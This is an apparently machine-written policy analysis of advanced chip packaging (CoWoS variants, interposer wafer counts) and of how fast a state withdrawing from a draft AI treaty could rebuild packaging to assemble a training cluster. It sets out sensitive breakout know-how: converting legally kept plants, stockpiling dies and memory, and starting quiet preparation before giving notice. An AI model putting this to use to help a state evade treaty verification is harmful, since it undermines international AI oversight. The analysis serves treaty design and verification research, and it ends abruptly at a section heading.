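# Advanced packaging capacity and how fast a state could make AI chips after leaving an AI treaty

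## What 2.5D packaging is and why AI chips use it

Advanced packaging is the stage of chip manufacturing that joins several finished chips into one component, using wiring far finer than a circuit board can hold. Most accelerators (processors designed for AI arithmetic) depend on a form called 2.5D packaging. A factory places processor chips and stacks of memory side by side on a shared wiring layer, then mounts that layer on a larger base. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, sells its version as CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027 and puts TSMC's share of their packaging at 85.8%.

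Packaging therefore matters to anyone who designs or verifies a treaty limiting AI computing power. If such a treaty closed the lines that make AI chips and a state later withdrew, that state would want a cluster, a large group of accelerators wired together to train one model. How soon it got one would depend partly on how fast it could build, restart or convert packaging lines, which in turn depends on what those lines physically do.

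### From a finished wafer to an accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Each copy is called a die. Bare dies are fragile and their contacts are too small for a circuit board, so they must be packaged before use. In ordinary packaging, a factory tests the wafer, cuts it up, turns each good die face down and solders it to a substrate. The substrate is a small multilayer board whose copper wiring spreads the contacts far enough apart for a circuit board. Chip companies often hire an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, such as ASE in Taiwan, to do this work.

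That is enough for most chips, but AI accelerators need more because their processors constantly exchange data with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor inside the package. One graphics processor (GPU) and its HBM exchange several terabytes per second, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a Chinese article on the competition for CoWoS capacity.

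Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) report in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that each data wire to the memory on Amazon's Trainium3 accelerator carries 9.6 gigabits per second, the fastest they had seen for that generation of HBM. At that speed, one terabyte per second takes about 830 data wires and four terabytes per second take more than 3,300, not counting the connections for clock signals, power and ground.

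Ordinary packaging has trouble fitting in enough connections. The solder bumps that join silicon to a package substrate sit at least 130 µm apart in the large packages of 盛合晶微 (SJ Semiconductor), one of China's main advanced packaging firms, according to the company's *2026年半年度报告* (2026). 2.5D packaging uses much smaller microbumps, which sit about 30 to 60 µm apart according to *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a paper by TSMC engineers (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023). On a square grid, this spacing allows about 280 to 1,100 connections per square millimetre, compared with roughly 60 for the solder bumps.

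Wires are a tighter constraint than bumps because every signal between processor and memory has to cross the edge of the die, and only so many wires fit along each millimetre of that edge. *CarbonPATH* (2026) lists lines 6 to 10 µm wide, with equal gaps, for packages that route signals through polymer layers without any silicon. That allows 50 to 83 wires per millimetre in each layer. The finest silicon wiring that Hu and colleagues describe has 0.8 µm lines and 0.8 µm gaps, which allows 625. Longer links through a substrate also add delay and use more energy, according to *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026).

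### The interposer and its size limit

The solution is to put a layer with chip-like wiring, called an interposer, between the dies and the substrate. Strictly, an interposer is a thin slice of silicon, but TSMC also uses the word for layers of polymer or moulding compound that do the same job.

From the top down, a silicon-based 2.5D package has the following parts, much as *ATMPlace* (2025) sets them out:

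- the processor dies and HBM stacks, side by side
- microbumps
- a redistribution layer (RDL), fine metal wiring that routes signals sideways
- the silicon of the interposer, with through-silicon vias (TSVs), copper-filled holes that carry signals and power vertically
- larger solder bumps
- the package substrate.

The name CoWoS follows the order of assembly. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) divides it into chip-on-wafer, in which the factory bonds dies to an interposer, and on-substrate, in which it bonds the interposer to the package substrate. The packaging line need not make any of these parts. AnandTech's *3DFabric* pointed out that the GPU and the HBM come from different companies, and that another supplier can make the interposer. A state could therefore own a working packaging line but lack the parts to use it.

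Lithography, the optical process that prints circuits, limits how large an interposer can be made in a single exposure. The largest field a lithography tool can expose at once is the reticle limit, which Hu and colleagues give as 25.52 by 32.52 mm, or about 830 mm². A single processor die cannot exceed this limit, which is one reason designers split large processors into several dies. An interposer has to hold all of those dies plus the memory, so it must be larger than the limit. TSMC makes these larger interposers by stitching, which means exposing adjacent fields with different masks and joining the wiring at the seams.

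TSMC used four masks to make interposers of about 2,500 mm², three times the reticle limit. Larger interposers were possible but unattractive. Each extra mask slows the lithography, the seams become harder to align, and fewer interposers fit on each wafer, so each defect spoils more silicon.

### The three CoWoS variants

TSMC responded to the size limit by offering other kinds of interposer alongside the silicon one. The variants differ in what the wiring layer is made of, which matters for breakout because they require different production steps.

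CoWoS-S, the original version, places all the dies on one continuous piece of silicon. It entered volume production in 2012. *CoWoS®*, TSMC's product page, lists a maximum size of 3.3 times the reticle limit, or about 2,700 mm², and TSMC recommends its other variants for anything larger. 蘇 (2026), in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*, reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects CoWoS-S to remain in use for chips such as Microsoft's Maia 200. TrendForce puts its practical capacity at two processor dies and eight HBM stacks.

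CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with an RDL of copper wiring in polymer, and has been in volume production since 2023. Its lines and gaps are at least 2 µm wide, so it carries fewer wires per millimetre than silicon. But it is cheaper, and it flexes, which protects the solder joints when parts of the package expand at different rates. Amazon uses it for Trainium2 and Trainium3. Patel and colleagues describe the package as two separate CoWoS-R assemblies with six copper layers each, whose processor dies communicate through the substrate below. This design avoids a large interposer. Nvidia also uses CoWoS-R for its Vera processor, according to 华尔街见闻, but Vera is a general-purpose CPU, not an accelerator.

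CoWoS-L combines the other two approaches. TSMC embeds small silicon bridges, which link neighbouring dies, in a layer of moulding compound with RDLs on both faces. This puts dense silicon wiring only where dies need to exchange a lot of data, and a defect ruins one small bridge instead of a whole interposer. Volume production began in 2024 at 3.5 times the reticle limit. By August 2026, a version at 5.5 times the limit was in volume production, according to TrendForce's report of what TSMC told an industry conference.

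Most of the leading accelerators have moved to CoWoS-L. 蘇 lists Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators and Meta's MTIA 400 as users, and reports that TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to follow in 2027. 华尔街见闻 says Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs use it. It also includes the older Hopper generation, which is almost certainly wrong, since Hopper was on sale before CoWoS-L reached volume production. TrendForce expects Google to adopt a rival technology instead in 2027, Intel's EMIB-T, which puts silicon bridges in the substrate and needs no full interposer.

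### One package in numbers

The test package that Hu and colleagues built to prove CoWoS-L holds three processor dies and eight HBM stacks on an interposer of 43 by 58 mm, close to 2,500 mm². The interposer contains more than ten silicon bridges and sits on a substrate of 70 by 76 mm. At the 30 to 60 µm microbump spacing that the engineers give for CoWoS generally, each square millimetre under the dies has room for 280 to 1,100 connections. Packages now in volume production are larger but have the same arrangement.

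Packaging capacity is usually measured in wafers per month. These are 300 mm interposer wafers, not the wafers on which a fab prints processors. By area alone, each has room for at most 28 interposers of 43 by 58 mm, and in practice it holds fewer because rectangles leave unused space around the edge of a round wafer. A line rated at 1,000 wafers per month therefore produces well under 28,000 such packages a month.

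### Why an older plant could do this work

Interposer wiring is much finer than most packaging wiring but much coarser than the wiring on a chip. The table compares typical pitches, where pitch is the width of one line plus one gap, or the distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps. The multiples in the third column are based on a processor pitch of 23 nm. TSMC makes Trainium3's processor dies on its N3P process, which has a minimum pitch in the low 20s of nanometres, according to Patel and colleagues.

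| Structure | Pitch | Multiple of processor wiring | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest wiring on an N3P processor | low 20s of nm | 1 | Patel and colleagues |
| Finest wiring in a CoWoS-L silicon bridge | 1.6 µm | about 70 | Hu and colleagues |
| Finest polymer RDL in CoWoS-R | 4 µm | about 170 | TSMC |
| Microbumps | 30–60 µm | 1,300–2,600 | Hu and colleagues |
| Bumps to the package substrate | 130 µm or more | 5,700 or more | 盛合晶微 |

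The gap exists because the two kinds of wiring do different jobs. A processor's wiring has to connect billions of transistors within a few square centimetres, while an interposer's only has to carry some thousands of signals a few millimetres between dies. The interposer itself usually contains no transistors. Chipmakers were printing 0.8 µm features around 1990, and nothing in the table requires the extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools used to make leading-edge processors, which export controls keep out of China.

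Occamy, an open-source research processor, uses an interposer made with much older technology than its processor dies. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) reports that the two dies were made in GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, while the passive, four-layer interposer that carries them and their HBM comes from the same company's 65 nm generation, a technology of the mid-2000s. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) reports that the wires to the memory are 2.5 µm wide at a pitch of 4.1 µm, and at most 4.9 mm long. Occamy shows that HBM works on an interposer from an old process, but it has only two HBM stacks of an older type, so it is not evidence that a 65 nm plant could make large interposers at a good yield.

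Commercial practice also supports this. TrendForce reports that TSMC may buy silicon interposers from UMC and Vanguard, two Taiwanese foundries that specialise in older processes. TSMC has also converted a former display factory in Tainan into a packaging plant, AP8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

Not every packaging hall would be suitable for conversion. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) describes how packaging, once wholly separate from the fab, came to need the equipment and skills that fabs use to lay down metal wiring. 盛合晶微 tells its investors that advanced packaging is closer to wafer fabrication than to traditional packaging in cleanliness, precision and automation. The company has an interest in saying so, because it is explaining its advantage over rivals that started in traditional packaging, but the dimensions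 in the table support the claim. Old wafer fabs and display plants are probably better candidates, because they already have clean rooms and process thin films over large areas. They would still lack some necessary equipment, such as tools for etching deep TSVs and placing dies accurately on a wafer.

### When packaging would set the date

A withdrawing state needs processor dies, HBM and a CoWoS-class line, meaning any maker's line that can package large AI chips with stacked memory at comparable density. Its first cluster has to wait for whichever of these arrives last. Packaging could well be the slowest part if the state kept advanced fabs running for phones and cars while the treaty removed its packaging lines, or if it had hidden a stock of dies and memory. If it had to rebuild a leading-edge fab, a converted packaging line would more likely sit idle for lack of wafers. Packaging is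 easier than fabrication because its patterning is coarser, but it can still take longer if the state has to start it from nothing.

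## What an AI treaty would leave in place when a state withdraws

No treaty limits AI computing power, and governments have only begun to talk. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In late November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Any estimate of what a withdrawing state would have left must therefore start from draft treaties that researchers have published.

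*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers chip plants more fully than any other draft. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would have to be in a monitored data centre. But companies could keep running existing AI models and making new accelerators, so packaging lines would keep operating.

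### Packaging while the treaty is in force

Article VI of the draft puts chip production under international supervision. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the fabrication of processors and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips reach a monitored data centre. If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips until they can. Supervision of a plant ends once inspectors have overseen its closure or its switch to other products.

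The rules for equipment are stricter than the rules for chips. Members could trade AI chips among themselves with a presumption of approval. Transfers of AI chip-making equipment, which the draft defines to include advanced-packaging tools, would need the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The council would weigh the risk that the recipient diverts the tools or later withdraws. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a production line can supply chips for many years. They are especially worried about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain and then leaves.

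The council could also cap annual AI chip production, with the stated aim of preventing a rapid breakout. The cap would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but not for stockpiling. This would still leave a lot of packaging capacity. If accelerators last four years, replacement alone would require making chips equal to a quarter of the installed stock every year. Because the cap would limit chip output and not equipment, a plant could comply by running fewer shifts while keeping all its tools.

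Whether inspectors could supervise all this depends on how few plants there are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that they could, partly because TSMC dominates CoWoS packaging and no other company offers an alternative at comparable scale or yield. Only three companies make HBM, one company makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Inspectors would have to watch only a handful of sites, and governments could halt production there if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that no one could make frontier AI chips in a covert fab today, because the fabs needed are too large and complex to build in secret.

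This seems right for fabs but applies less well to packaging. Interposer wiring is tens of times coarser than processor wiring, so a hidden packaging line is easier to imagine than a hidden leading-edge fab. It would still need processor dies and HBM, which are the parts inspectors could track most easily. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which might well decide whether inspectors get access.

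Other proposals would constrain packaging less. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include some tracking of chip production. Only two, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, have production caps or export controls on fab equipment. Under most of the others, a state could withdraw with as much packaging capacity as it had chosen to build.

### Notice and removal

Article XV allows a member to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues take from arms-control treaties. The member must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes handing over its large chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) to council-approved control, or making them permanently inoperable.

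The article's only example of such an asset is advanced computer chip manufacturing equipment, and it does not name packaging tools. Elsewhere the draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28 nm process or better, but an interposer can be made on an older process. Negotiators could close this gap in an annex, and the duty to certify that the state "will be unable" to build dangerous AI might justify a broad reading. Under the current text, though, a withdrawing state could argue that the council has no authority over some of the tools on a packaging line.

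Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. Finke imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. In Finke's view, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that state. Finke assumes that the limit corresponds to roughly one large American data centre and takes construction times from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, while the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four. Finke bases the notice period on the shorter time.

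The figure depends on construction times not changing and on members being unable to reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up. Finke concedes that large-scale monitoring might let them do so, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no capable state remained outside the treaty.

The two periods differ because Scher and colleagues want enough time to dismantle a departing state's AI industry under supervision, while Finke wants members to be free of the treaty before a rival overtakes them, which rules out a long notice period. The outsider in Finke's scenario already has its chips, so the four months include no time for making or packaging them and are not evidence of how fast a state could rebuild a packaging line.

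Both notice periods have precedents. Finke's survey of treaties lists three months for the Biological Weapons Convention and for New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. It lists six months for the original START, 12 months for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and two years for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Four months is at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

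Existing chips are a bigger problem for relying on packaging to slow a breakout. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, large clusters keep running in monitored data centres. A state that expelled the inspectors and kept the clusters could start a prohibited training run without packaging any new chips. Packaging capacity would determine how soon the state could break out only if those clusters were gone, disabled or too small for its purposes. One way to disable them, which Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their text, is to install switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Using them would make the chips worthless but leave the packaging lines intact.

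### Would a departing state give up its plants?

North Korea is the usual test case for treaty withdrawal. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but reversed this before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, citing what it saw as hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. Scher and colleagues admit that these consequences did not stop the nuclear programme, and say that barriers to withdrawal are challenging in practice.

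North Korea's exit shows that a government that badly wants a weapon may accept years of sanctions to get it. Finke notes, however, that no other member has used the NPT's withdrawal clause. The exit also does not show how a state would respond to the removal duty that Scher and colleagues describe, which they say goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

The motive for leaving probably matters more than the precedent. In Finke's scenario, a member withdraws because a rival is about to catch up. Such a state wants more computing power, but Article XV would require it to give up what it has, which would defeat the purpose of withdrawing. A government that left because it resented the inspections, or because new leaders thought the risks were exaggerated, might be more willing to bargain over its plants.

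Scher and colleagues rely on the threat of force to change this calculation. Article XII permits sanctions, cyberattacks, seizure of clusters and, as a last resort, military strikes against any state that is credibly trying to build superintelligence, including one that has left. That threat would weigh heavily on a small state but less on the United States or China, which are also the two council members. Proactive council decisions need consensus, and neither Article III, which sets up the council, nor Article XV suspends a member's vote when it gives notice of withdrawal. Either country could therefore obstruct the council's supervision of its own disarmament as it left, though other members could still act alone under Article XII.

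Removal of the tools is possible but not certain. It is more likely for a weak state than a strong one, and even a cooperative government might have shipped out only some of its tools by the time the year ended.

### Four starting cases

What remains on the day of withdrawal falls into four cases, all concerning plants on the state's own territory. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a separate arrangement under the draft, so an American or Chinese withdrawal would not by itself cover Taiwanese production lines.

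| Case | Lines that package AI chips | Related plants | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running | Working, perhaps under a production cap | In place | The state refuses removal, or breaks the treaty without giving notice |
| 2. Idle but intact | Stopped, with tools still installed | In place | The treaty halts production without dismantling the plants |
| 3. Removed, related plants left | Tools gone or permanently disabled | In place | The state complies with a removal duty limited to AI equipment |
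| 4. All removed | Gone | Gone | The treaty dismantles the wider chip industry as well |

"Related plants" are factories with buildings, tools and staff that a state might use for 2.5D packaging, such as older wafer fabs, display plants and some ordinary packaging plants. Some of these may prove unsuitable. The work left to do grows across the cases, from restarting a line to building one from nothing.

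Case 1 follows from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which lets production continue. Case 2 would follow from a stricter treaty. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists shutting down fabs as a possible measure, with satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that they stay shut. Those methods can show that a plant is idle, but the plant is still there. Scher and colleagues also consider a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring and anti-smuggling efforts prove infeasible. Inspectors would then have to check that plants made only other chips or had closed.

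The draft's own rules lead towards Case 3. Article VI leaves members free to buy and sell equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips. Over ten years of membership, a state could equip fabs that make chips for phones, cars and industrial electronics without asking the council. These fabs use lithography, etching and deposition tools, and many of the tools that form an interposer's wiring are of the same general kinds. A tool comes under the stricter rules when it is used on AI chips, so two identical machines in neighbouring buildings could have different legal status.

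Article VI restricts sales of non-AI equipment to states outside the agreement only if the equipment is for advanced chips. Because the threshold is 28 nm, the tools used to make Occamy's 65 nm interposer fall well outside that category. Read literally, the article would let a state keep buying such tools even after it left, as long as nobody could show they were for AI chips. In practice, its suppliers' governments would probably object.

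Plants that once packaged AI chips could also be among the related plants. If a company converts a CoWoS-class line to other products under supervision, the monitoring requirement ends, but the building, clean room and many of the staff may remain.

How much equipment the removal duty covers also affects whether packaging is the bottleneck. If the council takes only equipment used for AI chips, the state keeps its other advanced fabs. If the council takes all equipment for chips at 28 nm or better, the state keeps its older plants but loses its source of modern processor dies. Both outcomes are case 3, but only the first is likely to make packaging the bottleneck.

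Case 4 is the closest to the longest estimate in the literature. Scher and colleagues write that if existing chips and the chip supply chain were decommissioned, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the AI infrastructure it wanted. They give no source or calculation for this estimate, which appears in a reply to critics who think their plan leaves too much hardware in existence. They decided against decommissioning because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI.

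Their decade assumes that the state has lost its accelerators, advanced fabs, memory plants and presumably its foreign suppliers of tools. It is an estimate for a whole industry, so it is little guide to how long packaging alone would take. Barnett (2026) doesn't supply that estimate either, but observes in *The Closing Window* that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. That is a reason to doubt that someone will soon invent a way to make AI chips without giant fabs. A state rebuilding a known process could work from existing designs and might still have engineers who had run it, so it should need less time than the inventors did. It is unclear how much less time fabs would need, and the decade may be about right for them, but it is probably far too long for a packaging line in case 3.

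### When the clock starts

Breakout time here is the time from a state's decision to leave or break the treaty until it has a cluster large enough for a banned training run. Scher and colleagues use the term for the time until a group creates superintelligence, which would also include the training and any research it required.

A state may keep its decision to leave secret. Other members learn of it when they receive the notice, or earlier if they spot something odd, and the state becomes legally free of the treaty only after the notice. These dates can be more than a year apart, so an estimate means little without a stated starting point. The table assumes a state that decides to leave six months before it gives notice and needs 18 months of work to get its cluster. The 18 months is a round number for illustration, not an estimate.

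| Notice period | When work begins | Months from decision | Months from notice | Months from legal exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | At the decision | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 months | At the decision | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 months | At legal exit | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 months | At legal exit | 28 | 22 | 18 |

A longer notice period delays a state only if the state waits for it to end before starting work. If the state starts on the day it decides to leave, it finishes the cluster on the same date under either treaty, and the notice period affects only whether that date falls before or after the legal exit. A real state would probably do something in between. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member could lawfully build a clean room and buy ordinary chip-making tools before giving notice, and leave the conspicuous steps until later.

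How much a state could do unnoticed is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor, and expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify claims about chip production. Those methods should work well against a secret AI chip plant, but less well against a plant that operated legally until its owner switched it to AI chips.

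Estimates of what a state can do should therefore start from the decision, and estimates of how long others have to respond should start from the notice or the first visible sign of preparation. The legal exit is a poor starting point for either, because a state that simply breaks the treaty never reaches it, and members may disagree about whether it has happened. Finke reports that many NPT members still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. Under Finke's own proposal, the agreement would end after five years unless the members settled on conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two years. A state that expected it to lapse could prepare for that known date without ever announcing that it meant to leave.

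## How many interposer wafers a training cluster needs

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 8,000 interposer wafers. Nvidia used that many roughly every eight days in 2025, going by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology* of 377,000 CoWoS wafers for the year. The calculation behind the first figure is short:

wafers = packages ÷ (interposers per wafer × assembly yield)

Assembly yield is the share of packages that work after all the packaging steps. Dividing the total number of wafers by the number of months allowed gives the wafers per month that the line must process. Epoch AI uses the same formula to estimate how much CoWoS capacity each chip designer consumes. The number of interposers per wafer is the input that needs the most care.

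### Interposers per wafer

A common approximation for the number of pieces that fit on a round wafer, used for example in AgentCalc's *Semiconductor Wafer Yield Calculator*, is

N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one piece. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a piece. The second subtracts the pieces lost at the edge. It divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square piece, so it assumes that the wafer loses one piece for every diagonal that fits around the rim.

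An interposer the size of three reticles, each 26 by 33 mm, has an area of 2,574 mm². Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by that gives 27.5 interposers. Subtracting an estimated 13.1 for the area lost at the wafer's edge leaves about 14.

The edge correction removes less than a tenth of the count for a 100 mm² chip, so a small error in it hardly matters, but it removes almost half for a three-reticle interposer. The formula also has no term for shape, which matters a lot when only four or five pieces fit across the wafer.

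An exact count of the pieces that fit on a wafer requires a layout. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for multi-die packages, shrinks the wafer's circle to exclude the unusable edge and enlarges each piece to allow for the saw cuts. It then places the pieces on a grid, because a saw blade cuts straight across the whole wafer. *Fovea* (2026), a design tool for very large chips, accepts a layout only if every piece lies entirely inside the usable area.

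The formula above gives more than 14 three-reticle interposers per wafer. With 3 mm left free around the wafer's edge, a centred grid holds 17 interposers of 52 by 49.5 mm, or 20 of 44 by 58.5 mm, although both have the same area. de Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several such formulas with exact counts and supplied coefficients that make them accurate enough across different areas and shapes. The formula above does not include these coefficients.

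The formula's error grows with interposer size. Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker, plans an interposer of eight reticles, or 6,640 mm², and expects to fit four on a 300 mm wafer, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Scales Up Advanced Packaging, Targets 8-Reticle Interposers With 600mm Panels* (2026), while the formula gives 2.5. At 14 reticles, which TSMC's roadmap reaches in 2028, the formula gives slightly less than zero, though two squares of that area would fit side by side on the wafer.

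For accelerators on sale today, the only published counts of chips per wafer are estimates. Epoch AI bases its counts on public specifications and analysts' reports because the companies do not disclose the figures (*FAQ*). *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note by Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), lists chips per CoWoS wafer for most major accelerators. The table compares four of these counts with the formula's results.

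| Accelerator | Interposer area used | Formula | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,620 mm² | 27 | 27 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,800 mm² | 13 | 14 |
| AMD MI300 | 2,830 mm² | 12 | 12 |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 3,430 mm² | 9 | 8 |

The first two areas are the sum of the processor dies and 11 by 11 mm for each memory stack (the footprint Epoch AI uses), plus an assumed 5% for gaps. The H200 has one die of 814 mm² and six stacks, and the B300 has two dies of about 850 mm² each and eight stacks. The MI300 area is the maximum interposer size for that generation, according to 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors with 40X the performance*. The Rubin area is four reticles, as reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors*.

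The agreement is good, but the analysts may have used a similar formula, which weakens it as evidence. Chan and colleagues also multiply wafers by chips per wafer to get shipments, without separately deducting failed packages, so their chips-per-wafer counts may already account for some losses. Those losses could explain why Rubin's count is low, as could an interposer larger than four reticles.

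Company totals provide a rougher check. UBS expected Nvidia to use 678,000 wafers and make 7.4 million GPUs in 2026, or about 11 per wafer (Zuhair, *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*). An earlier Morgan Stanley forecast implies about nine per wafer (SemiMedia, *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026*, 2025). These averages combine several types of GPU, and some of the wafers carry no GPUs. Chan and colleagues assign 90,000 of Nvidia's 875,000 wafers for 2026 to its Vera CPU and another 60,000 to networking and other chips.

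Fourteen per wafer is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a three-reticle interposer, though probably slightly pessimistic. A line that got 20 from each wafer would need 30% fewer wafers than the estimates below.

### A worked example

Suppose a state wants 100,000 working packages with three-reticle interposers, and 90% of packages survive assembly. At 14 interposers per wafer, it needs 100,000 ÷ (14 × 0.9), or about 7,900 wafers, which is 1,320 a month over six months. The table repeats the calculation for one million packages and for larger interposers, using the published counts of eight per wafer for Rubin and four for the Rapidus design.

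| Interposer | Wafers for 100,000 packages | Per month over six months | Wafers for one million packages | Per month over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reticles, 14 per wafer | 7,900 | 1,320 | 79,400 | 13,200 |
| Rubin, 8 per wafer | 13,900 | 2,310 | 138,900 | 23,100 |
| Eight reticles, 4 per wafer | 27,800 | 4,630 | 277,800 | 46,300 |

The larger interposers are less wasteful than they appear here. They usually carry more processor silicon, so a state would need fewer packages for the same computing power.

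A yield of 90% is low for an established line, but a new line may not reach that. Epoch AI assumes 95 to 99% for TSMC's CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L. A state in a hurry might accept a 50% yield, in which case 100,000 working packages would take 14,300 wafers, or 2,380 a month.

The bigger loss from a poor yield is the processor dies and memory, which usually can't be recovered from a failed package. At 90% yield, the state needs about 111,000 sets of dies and memory to make 100,000 working packages. At 50% it needs 200,000 sets, which is 1.6 million HBM stacks if each package holds eight.

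A stockpile could be large enough to cover that. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Samsung shipped about seven million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls took effect. That is more than four times what the low-yield case requires, though the stacks were probably an older type of HBM. Processor dies can be stockpiled too. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it could package them and left them in storage at TSMC.

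The monthly figures also hold only if the line can start wafers throughout all six months. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks, with a range of six to ten, from a chip entering the packaging line to the finished accelerator shipping. For the last accelerator to ship by the end of the sixth month, its wafer must start about two months earlier. Starting the same total number of wafers in just over four months requires a capacity of about 1,900 a month instead of 1,320.

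### Weaker chips need more packaging

A state cares more about computing power than the number of packages. Treaty proposals often measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed divided by the speed of Nvidia's H100 in the same number format. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

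Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C, which uses a 7 nm-class process, range from about 750 to 800 trillion operations per second, or about 0.8 times the speed of an H100. Huawei's announced speed for its newer Ascend 950 is one quadrillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about half the H100's speed in that format. The table shows what 100,000 H100-equivalents would require at different chip speeds, assuming 14 interposers per wafer and 90% yield.

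| H100-equivalents per package | Packages | Wafers | Per month over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100,000 | 7,900 | 1,320 |
| 0.8 | 125,000 | 9,900 | 1,650 |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 15,900 | 2,650 |
| 0.25 | 400,000 | 31,700 | 5,290 |

The last row is a pessimistic case in which the chips are slow or the state's software and networking waste much of their speed. Peak ratings are a poor guide to either problem, so 0.8 is best read as an upper estimate for the 910C in a real training run.

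Slower chips sometimes have smaller interposers, which offsets part of the extra demand. The 910C combines two dies of the kind in the older Ascend 910B, which has one die and, according to Epoch AI, four memory stacks. Even with the largest die a lithography tool can print, a 910B package would need an interposer of only about 1,400 mm², and the formula puts 33 of those on a wafer. At 0.4 H100-equivalents each, they provide about 13 H100-equivalents per wafer before losses. A wafer of 910C interposers provides about 11, from 14 packages at 0.8 each, so splitting the 910C in two makes little difference to the number of wafers needed.

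An interposer wafer carries about 27 H200s, each with a processor as fast as an H100's, so the Chinese design needs more than twice as many wafers as the H200 for the same computing power.

A weak fab can also lead designers to use more packaging. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes a strategy in which Chinese companies make smaller dies, which are easier to produce at a reasonable yield, and use advanced packaging to make up for the older process. This moves some of the difficulty of making the accelerator from the fab to the packaging line.

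### How large a cluster to plan for

The answer depends on whether the state wants to break a treaty limit, hide a cluster or match the largest ones in the world.

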